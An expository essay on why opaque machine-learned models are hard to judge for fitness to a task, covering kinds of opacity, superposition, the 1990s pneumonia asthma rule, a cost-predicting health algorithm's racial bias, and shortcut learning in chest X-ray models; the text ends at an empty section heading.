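# Why Opaque Machine-Learned Models Are Hard to Judge for Fit to a Problem

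## Learned models and what makes them opaque

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose numerical settings were fitted to data rather than written by a person. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and every modern chatbot is built on one. Developers usually judge a learned model by counting how often its outputs are right on cases kept back from training. Whether the model suits its intended job is a wider question, and people who try to answer it by looking inside the model often fail. Beisbart (2026) observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to explain why an AI system gives a certain output for a given input.

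A model is opaque to a person if they cannot work out the reasons for its outputs, even with full access to the model.

### Fitting a model to examples

In supervised learning, someone collects inputs with the right answers, called labels, and a training algorithm searches for settings that reproduce those answers. Suppose three flats of 30, 40 and 50 square metres rent for 600, 840 and 1,000 euros a month, and the model is rent = *w* × area. The number *w* is the model's only parameter, meaning a setting that training adjusts. With *w* = 15 the model predicts 450, 600 and 750 euros, and misses by 150, 240 and 250. A larger *w* shrinks the misses, but no value removes all three. The sum of their squares is smallest at *w* = 20.32, so training sets *w* to that value without anyone choosing it. The model then predicts a rent of 1,219 euros for an unseen flat of 60 square metres.

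A neural network is made the same way, but with a longer formula and far more parameters. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, older spam filters and customer-risk models had hundreds or thousands of parameters, while large language models have tens or hundreds of billions.

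A model could reproduce its training answers by memorising them, so developers test it on cases that were not in its training data. They might train it on 800 randomly chosen X-rays from a labelled set of 1,000 and hold out the other 200. If the model gets 184 of those 200 right, its held-out accuracy is 92 percent. As Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the training and test cases typically come from the same distribution. The 92 percent therefore estimates the model's accuracy on similar X-rays from the same source.

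A useless model can also have high accuracy. If 180 of the 200 held-out X-rays show healthy lungs, a program that answers "healthy" every time scores 90 percent. A second common measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two ill patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, it correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. It fails only where the healthy 0.7 outranks the ill 0.4, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The program that always answers "healthy" gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie. A tie counts as half, which makes its AUC 0.5. A tester can compute either measure from the model's outputs and the right answers, without looking at its parameters.

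### Reading code and reading weights

Suppose the specification for a hand-written loan program requires the bank to refuse applicants who are more than 90 days behind on payments, but one line of the code compares the delay with 60. A reviewer can find that fault without running the program, because the line has a meaning that can be compared with a sentence in the specification. The reviewer can also check intermediate steps. If the program computes a debt ratio before making its decision, the specification can define "debt ratio" and the reviewer can check the arithmetic.

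A reviewer of a trained network for the same job gets a file of perhaps several million numbers. The closest thing to a specification is the set of labelled examples plus the measure of error. These define what the network should output but not what any individual neuron should compute, so the reviewer has no standard for calling any single number in the file a mistake.

Learned networks are opaque because of training, not because of the network format. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents networks whose weights were set by hand, so every weight has a known function. The paper adds that trained networks are not readable in this way, since a trained network with the same function may have its neurons shuffled, rescaled and entangled. Even a layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

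Shuffling alone is probably a minor obstacle, at least for a machine reader. In the experiments in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model worked directly on the weights of other networks. Astra passed all 478 tasks, at every difficulty level, on networks whose weights a program had constructed. Some of these networks contained several counters and a small state machine, and the program had shuffled and rescaled their units to hide the design. On trained networks, Astra did well on a number of tasks, but its pass rate fell as the tasks got harder. Something other than the order of the neurons makes trained weights hard to work with, probably entanglement.

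### Kinds of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, which a company or government could end by disclosing the model. The second is the reader's lack of training, which the reader can overcome by learning to read code or hiring an expert. The third is scale, which prevents even an expert with full access from understanding the model. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's diagnosis of this third case as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Creel studies only the opacity that troubles skilled people. This kind matters most for judging fit, because publishing the weights does not reduce it.

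Philosophers of science have started from a definition of opacity developed in work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies the weaker definition to learned models. Whether a process counts as opaque therefore depends on which elements are relevant, and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. Readers of a mathematical proof, for example, may disagree about whether a step is part of the justification or too trivial to list.

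Because the definition names an agent, the same network can be more opaque to one reader than to another, and the readers need not be human. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude a prompt containing the weights of four networks that had learned to play Atari games, and asked which game each network played. Claude had no tools and no list of candidates. It named Pong and Freeway in five attempts out of five and Breakout in four out of five, but failed every time on the fourth game. It did just as well on the same three when the networks had been permuted. For every correct answer, Claude used which actions the final layer distinguished and which bytes of the console's memory had unusually large weights in the first layer. It then had to recall what those bytes stand for in each game. Claude did read the weights, with the help of an enormous memory, but identifying the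 game falls well short of explaining how the network plays or when it would play badly.

How useful an explanation is depends on its purpose as well as its reader. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that an applicant refused by a bank may want to know what change would have led to a different decision, but that this is less useful to an engineer looking for a bug. Someone judging whether a model fits a problem is closer to the engineer, and needs to know how the model treats cases in general.

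Creel instead asks which part of a computation is hidden, and distinguishes three levels at which a person may or may not understand a system.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Large climate models can lose it even though people wrote all the code, because programmers patch them with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation.
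- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed.
- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its hardware and its data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the program would reveal it.

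Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others, and a trained network shows why this matters. Given the weights and an image, a person could trace each neuron's response through a smaller network and arrive at the final classification. The trace would still not show why the network got the image right, or how much each neuron contributed. We know how the *learning* algorithm works but not the algorithm it produced, so we lack functional transparency.

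Lipton offers two tests that a reviewer can apply more directly. A model is simulatable if a human can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns against relying too much on decomposability, because a weight that looks meaningful can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy. Creel objects to simulatability because following one input to its output isn't enough to make a program transparent. For example, a program might be easy to follow only on the path that leads immediately to an error message.

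### Two hard cases

A decision tree is a series of nested if-else questions that an algorithm has learned from data, and each leaf of the tree is a final answer. Textbooks treat trees as the standard example of a readable model, and small trees are readable. In an evenly balanced tree with 10,000 leaves, any one case passes through at most 14 questions, so a clerk could work out the answer in a minute. Each question is in plain terms, such as whether blood pressure is above 150. For a single decision, the tree therefore passes both of Lipton's tests.

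As a whole it does not. The tree contains 9,999 questions, and a reviewer who gave each leaf one minute would need 167 hours, more than four working weeks, and would then have to remember how the leaves fit together. Lipton accepts the consequence: a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Søgaard reaches the same verdict through a test of his own. He takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property at a time, and asks whether the model turns opaque. Nonlinearity does not do it, because small decision trees are nonlinear and readable. Continuous values do not do it either. Size does. A tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions is, in his terms, inference-opaque, which means that experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, it gives the outputs it gives. (He treats separately the question of how the parameters arose from the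 training data, which can stay obscure even in a network with two parameters, since the order of the examples affects the result.)

A reviewer can still search the big tree, because each question in it has a stated meaning. For example, the reviewer can list every leaf that refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode. So although the tree is opaque to someone reading it from end to end, it is much less opaque to someone checking a specific suspicion.

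The other hard case is a network small enough to print on a page. Søgaard offers what he calls a bold hypothesis, that "No small models are inference-opaque." *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies ways of understanding neural networks, appears to contain counterexamples. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The weights are public, and a person could reproduce an output in an afternoon with a calculator, so on a generous reading the networks are simulatable. Yet according to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they do not think the field is close to fully understanding the rest.

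Søgaard could answer that 1,408 parameters is not small, or that ARC asks for more than an expert's general account of why outputs follow from inputs. ARC does have a particular sense of "fully understand" in mind. But 1,408 is less than a seventh of the number of leaves on the tree, and someone reading the tree at least knows what each question means. Size seems sufficient for opacity but not necessary, since the small networks fail on decomposability, which is where the tree does well.

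### Why a single neuron rarely stands for a single idea

Reviewers have difficulty understanding a network by examining its neurons one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and collaborators found that some neurons in the models they had studied corresponded cleanly to features of the input, but that this seemed rare in large language models.

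Their explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent many more features, or recurring properties of the input, than it has neurons. It can do so if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of all neuron activity, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, rather than to its own neuron.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. The colours are represented by pairs of activations that point 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Red raises the first neuron's activation and green and blue lower it, so its activation alone is not enough to tell which colours are present. An activation of zero could mean no colour, or full-strength green with half-strength red, and distinguishing these cases requires both neurons.

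The colours can be recovered with the formula ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *x* lists how strongly each feature is present, *W* holds the arrows, and *b* is a correction that can be zero in this example. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ compares the neurons' joint activity, *Wx*, with each arrow, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. For red alone, the comparison gives (1, −1/2, −1/2), which ReLU turns into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). Red and green together give (1/2, 1/2, −1), which becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the right two colours are recovered at half strength. When all three colours are present, the arrows cancel and the result is (0, 0, 0), so none of them is recovered.

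So the scheme depends on few features being present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when the arrows all sit at equal angles in a suitably balanced arrangement, *d* neurons are enough to recover any combination of up to about √*d* features, within a constant factor. Most inputs contain only a small share of what a language model might have to represent (a sentence about Lisbon is rarely also about date formats and enzymes), so the model has a lot of room to pack features together.

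A shortage of neurons may not fully explain why neurons become polysemantic. The small networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) developed polysemantic neurons even though they had fewer features than neurons. One hypothesis is that there are many more overlapping ways to encode a computation than clean ones, so training is more likely to settle on an overlapping one. Either way, a reviewer finds the weights organised by neuron, while what the network has learned is spread over directions that nobody has labelled.

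### From opacity to fit

A model's fit to a problem is its suitability for a stated use. That takes in the right target, the right cases, and relations that still hold once people act on the output. The case for thinking that opacity gets in the way of judging fit has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. Fit is more than held-out accuracy.
2. The rest of fit depends on what the model has learned.
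3. Opacity hides what the model has learned from reviewers.
4. So reviewers of opaque models cannot fully judge fit.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm that should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, although nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. He adds that the demand for interpretation suggests people want something that is not captured by scores computed from a model's outputs and the right answers.

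The standard illustration of premises 2 and 3 is a 1990s project that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. In the data it did, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they tended to recover. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. The researchers noticed the fault because the model consisted of rules in plain language, and they could read the one about asthma. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach think the researchers might otherwise have missed it. In a neural network, the same pattern would have been somewhere in the weights, with no readable rule stating it. The philosopher Boge regards this as a dimension of opacity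 peculiar to AI. It may be unclear how a complex simulation arrives at its output, but with a trained network it is also unclear what exactly it has learned.

The step to premise 4 is the most disputable part of the argument. It assumes that reviewers have no other way to judge the rest of a model's fit, but they often do. They can gather new cases from the place where the model will be used, or run it on a small scale and count the errors. Some philosophers hold that a good enough record of this kind is sufficient. The pneumonia model is a difficult case for this view because every recorded outcome for an asthmatic patient already reflected the intensive care they received. More data from the same hospitals would have reinforced the mistake, and testing it directly would have meant withholding that care and seeing which patients died.

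## What it means for a model to fit a problem

A model's fit depends on what it is used for. The same parameters can be suitable for one job and dangerous in another, so judging fit requires specifying which cases the model will be used on and what people will do with its output.

### Goodness of fit, accuracy and fairness

Statisticians use the term "goodness of fit" for something narrower, which is how closely a model reproduces its training data. If a model estimates rent at 20.32 euros per square metre, its errors on the rents of the three flats in its training data are about 10, 27 and 16 euros. Those errors are the same whether a tenant uses the model to check an offer in the same street or a bank uses it to value offices abroad.

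Held-out accuracy comes closer to measuring fit because it is calculated on new cases, but those cases come from the same source as the training data and are scored against the answers recorded there. If the actual task involves cases from elsewhere, requires a different answer, or changes what happens to people after the prediction, the score measures performance on a related but different task.

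Fairness is separate from how well a model serves its purpose. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe four popular definitions of fairness. One, demographic parity, requires a model to give different groups the same predictions on average. A lottery for hospital beds would satisfy this definition but be useless for finding the sickest patients. A model can also serve its owner's purpose very well when that purpose is unjust. Fairness becomes part of fit when the stated use includes it, as when a hospital wants to give extra care to its sickest patients, whatever their race.

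### Four conditions

A model fits a use if it meets four conditions.

- The target is the one wanted. The model has to predict the quantity on which the decision depends, or something that tracks it closely for every group of people concerned.
- The data represent the cases. Training and test cases have to resemble those the model will meet, including in how people measured and recorded them.
- The learned relations survive action. If people will act on the output, the patterns behind it have to hold once they do.
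- The errors are tolerable. Every model makes mistakes, and what matters is which mistakes as well as how many.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives overlapping reasons why a high test score may not be enough: the objective may be flawed, features may be missing, and later cases may differ from the training cases. It adds that using a model may change the cases it receives. A held-out test directly measures only the errors, and even that measurement can mislead if one of the other conditions fails. The pneumonia project of the 1990s had trouble with all four.

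### The pneumonia project

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their first dataset, which covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. It included 46 facts about each patient and whether they died in hospital, as about 11 percent did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

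When deciding whom to admit, accuracy was a poor guide to which model to use, because sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) varied how heavily a program that learned if-then rules weighted each kind of mistake. When both counted equally, the rules got 90 percent of the test patients right by classifying almost everyone as low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died.

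The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1 percent among patients called low-risk. The program reached that level when it counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The resulting rules were far less accurate, classifying only 45 percent of all patients correctly, but they were far better for deciding whom to send home, because only 15 of the 1,521 patients they called low-risk died.

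A more serious problem was that the data included only hospital patients, with nobody treated at home. The 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues states the assumption this requires, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. The ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, which the paper rules out as unethical. The data also differed, less seriously, from what a doctor knows when deciding on admission, because the recorded findings were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital.

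A second dataset partly fixed this problem. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients from five institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home. It also widened the target from death to "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The wider target mattered because 57 percent of the dire outcomes in the test set did not involve a death.

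On this dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The gap overstates how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model, though people often quote it as the measure of that loss. The rule learner scored 0.85 with 35 rules, while the network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, and the difference between their scores on 686 test patients was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it on half as many patients, so something had probably gone wrong in the larger run. On the first dataset, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

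### Why the researchers rejected the network

The network was the most accurate model, and the team considered it for a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces their decision against it to the asthma rule, which the rule learner had produced from one of the two datasets.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested intensive care as one explanation, and added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact, while in Caruana's later account it is the doctors'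 informed and plausible guess. In both accounts, the low death rate came from the care and not from the asthma.

The team had already written down the general assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would be at low risk at home. From the rule, they learned of one group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it there by changing the negative weight on asthma to zero or a positive number. They assumed the network had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have repaired the network by retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling every asthmatic patient as a death, though relabelling would have mixed up care with dying.

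Caruana later wrote that removing the variable does not solve the problem. The asthmatic patients would still be in the data with their good outcomes, and a model could partly identify them through related variables such as wheezing. Weld and Bansal suggest instead adding a variable that records whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. The model could then attribute the good outcomes to that care, and asthma itself would probably appear as a risk.

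The researchers rejected the network because they could not tell what else, besides the asthma pattern, it had learned that might need fixing. They gave pregnancy as an example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and a hospital that relied on it might have sent these women home. The researchers used logistic regression instead.

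The team could have tested the network without reading it, by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. This works well when someone already suspects a particular problem. With 46 variables, the team could even have tested each one separately. But a network can also respond to combinations of variables, and 46 variables make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide in each case whether the response was a mistake, a real effect of the disease, or an effect of treatment.

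Readable rules could also miss problems. Two decades later, Caruana's group trained a readable model on the first dataset and found that a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain. Caruana believes the old network had learned this pattern too. That is an inference from the data, but it supports the original worry that asthma was not the only problem.

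### Right for an insurer, wrong for a hospital

Caruana points out that whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on who is using the model. An insurance company forecasting deaths to set prices and set aside money for survivors' care will do better with a model that includes the pattern. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use the same model without repairing it.

The two need different probabilities:

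- the insurer needs P(death | asthma, usual care);
- the hospital needs P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

Hospital records contain a lot of evidence about how often asthmatic patients die under usual care and very little about how often they would die if doctors sent them home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent die under usual care and 20 percent would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5 percent is right for an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care, but a hospital using it to decide whom to send home would understate the risk by a factor of four.

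A held-out test from the same hospitals cannot reveal the difference, because the asthmatic patients in the test set also received the usual care, and about 5 percent of them died. One common way to score predicted probabilities is to count each death as 1 and each survival as 0, then average the squared differences between prediction and outcome, so a lower score is better. Among the asthmatic patients, a model that predicts 5 percent scores 0.0475 and one that predicts 20 percent scores 0.07. The second model scores worse, even though its prediction is the one the hospital needs. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) make the same point about the real data, that models score better on the test set when they predict patterns like this one.

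The model could also become unreliable for the insurer. If hospitals started sending asthmatic patients home, usual care would change and the model's forecasts would be too low.

In the second dataset, a reassuring result can hide the same difficulty. At the threshold the researchers examined, the network put 394 of the 686 test patients in the group for home treatment, and five of them, or 1.3 percent, had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those, or 1.8 percent, had a dire outcome. The network seems to send more people home at no extra risk, but 132 of its 394 patients had been in hospital, and the 2005 paper acknowledges that nobody knows how they would have done at home. The paper assumes that their outcomes would have been the same, which it considers reasonable for patients at such low risk. But asthmatic patients could look low-risk because of their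 treatment.

A trial of the decision itself gives better evidence. The 1997 paper proposed randomly giving a prediction tool to some doctors and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of roughly this kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Doctors who could see the output of a model predicting death used fewer hospital resources, without harm to patients' well-being. Such a trial tests whether the relations the model learned still hold when doctors act on its predictions, at least while they remain free to overrule it, but it could miss harm to a small group.

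### Predicting cost instead of need

The pneumonia researchers knew that they wanted to predict how ill patients would become. Many American health systems wanted to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, but they used a commercial algorithm that took a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted the patient's medical costs in the next. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

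Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained an algorithm's scores and the health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

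The model was a much worse guide to illness. Patients at the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the programme, and at that point Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to the way the health system treats Black patients, including their doctors' perceptions of them. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

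To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The original algorithm did not use race as an input, so it met the definition of fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and Loftus also discuss.

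The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, with a highest-risk group that accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. Anyone who chose between the two by how well they predicted cost would have picked the one less suited to finding people who needed help. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that moving away from a target based only on future cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

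The researchers could find this fault without reading the algorithm's parameters. They needed to know what it predicted, what scores it gave, and how ill the patients were. A short formula that predicted cost, with a clear weight on every input, would have had the same fault. Reading it might even have reassured a reviewer, because each weight would have made sense as a predictor of cost. Opacity is therefore not the only obstacle to judging fit. Anyone who knew that the algorithm predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a good stand-in for need, but health records were needed to show how much the two differed.

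But the people best placed to question the choice of target had little reason to, because predicting cost was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Doctors' judgement did not make up for the choice of target either. Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent that would have resulted from picking patients at random within each band of scores.

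## How a model can score well and still not fit

A developer can choose the right target and still get a model that predicts it by the wrong rule. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball. It will then do well on held-out photographs from the same set, where the orange objects are also basketballs, but misclassify pumpkins. Colour is a shortcut in this example, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no stable connection with it in the intended use.

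Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse usually failed if the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners unknowingly relaxed slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, which prompted him to stop.

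### Two models with the same score

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that detects a lung disease in X-rays, and half of its patients have the disease. Model A responds to signs of disease in the lungs. Model B responds only to a tag in the corner that shows which hospital took the picture. The data come from two hospitals, one where most patients have the disease and one where most don't, so the tag matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases. Each model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 held-out X-rays.

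If the two models make their errors independently, they disagree on 9.5 percent of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 95 X-rays. A developer who had both models would therefore know that they work differently, but could not use the correct answers to choose between them, because each model is right on about half of those 95. A developer who had trained only one model would not see the disagreement.

The group then opens a third hospital, where the tag carries no information about the diagnosis. Model A stays at 95 percent if the disease looks the same there, while Model B falls to 50 percent.

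Model B relies on a shortcut. The training process is underspecified because it could return either model and the held-out score would not distinguish them. The third hospital is an example of distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained and tested on. A shift can also happen within one hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second ended almost 11 months later.

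Overfitting is a different fault, in which a model learns accidents of its particular training examples. A model that had memorised its training patients might score 100 percent on them and 60 percent on new patients from the same two hospitals, so an ordinary held-out test would reveal the fault. Model B passes the same test because the tag is as informative in the held-out cases as in the training cases. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning (2024)*, researchers typically use "overfitted" more loosely, for any model that relies on correlations that fail at test time.

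### Many models, one score

Some training data make a shortcut unavoidable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model has to use the ink to get the highest score. Every model trained well on those data will share the fault, as with the asthma rule. Underspecification is different because a sound model would score as well as the faulty one, and which of them training produces depends on chance.

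Even a very simple model can be underspecified. A standard epidemic model has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. If it is 0.1 a day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 5 fits the data exactly as well as β = 0.15 with *D* = 20. But the first pair predicts that about 6 percent of the population will be infected at once at the peak, while the second predicts about 30 percent.

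Both parameters have plain meanings, so opacity did not cause this problem. Those meanings do make it easier to solve, because a doctor who knows that patients stay infectious for about five days can reject the second pair without waiting for the peak.

Nobody can find underspecification by inspecting the weights of a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for it by retraining. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large. A copy's rank on the standard test gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated images. On average, two copies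 disagreed on 16 percent of the standard test images, despite their nearly identical scores.

The researchers found a similar result with the language model BERT. They trained 100 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They then tested the versions on sentences where grammar alone settled the answer, and measured how closely each version's choices followed the actual share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes about professions much more than others.

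The medical results in the same paper are weaker. Ten eye-disease models varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, but only 287 images came from that camera. Ten skin-disease models also varied in accuracy, but chance could plausibly explain the variation for three of the four skin types examined. Still, the image and language experiments show that a safety check on one trained model does not necessarily apply to a retrained copy, even if the data, code and score are the same.

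### X-rays from other hospitals

The invented Model B has a close counterpart in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labelling software also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

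A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. AUC is the share of pairs of an ill and a healthy patient in which the model ranks the ill patient higher. In roughly three-quarters of the pooled pairs, the ill patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH. The network could order those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which raised the pooled score. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

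To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5 percent of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut raised the score that a developer would normally see and lowered the score at a new hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the second case is too large for that to explain. Pooling images from the two hospitals was an important part of the problem, since networks trained at just one of them did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they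 were trained.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams made shortcuts even easier to learn by taking their training X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, with positive images from a collection of 408 gathered from publications and websites and negative ones from 112,120 NIH images. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

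The researchers then altered the images to find out which features the networks relied on. X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two collections. In one pair of images, swapping the markers raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative patient and cut them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Simpler networks lost as much performance at new hospitals, so a smaller model would not have solved the problem.

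### Shortcuts learned without labels

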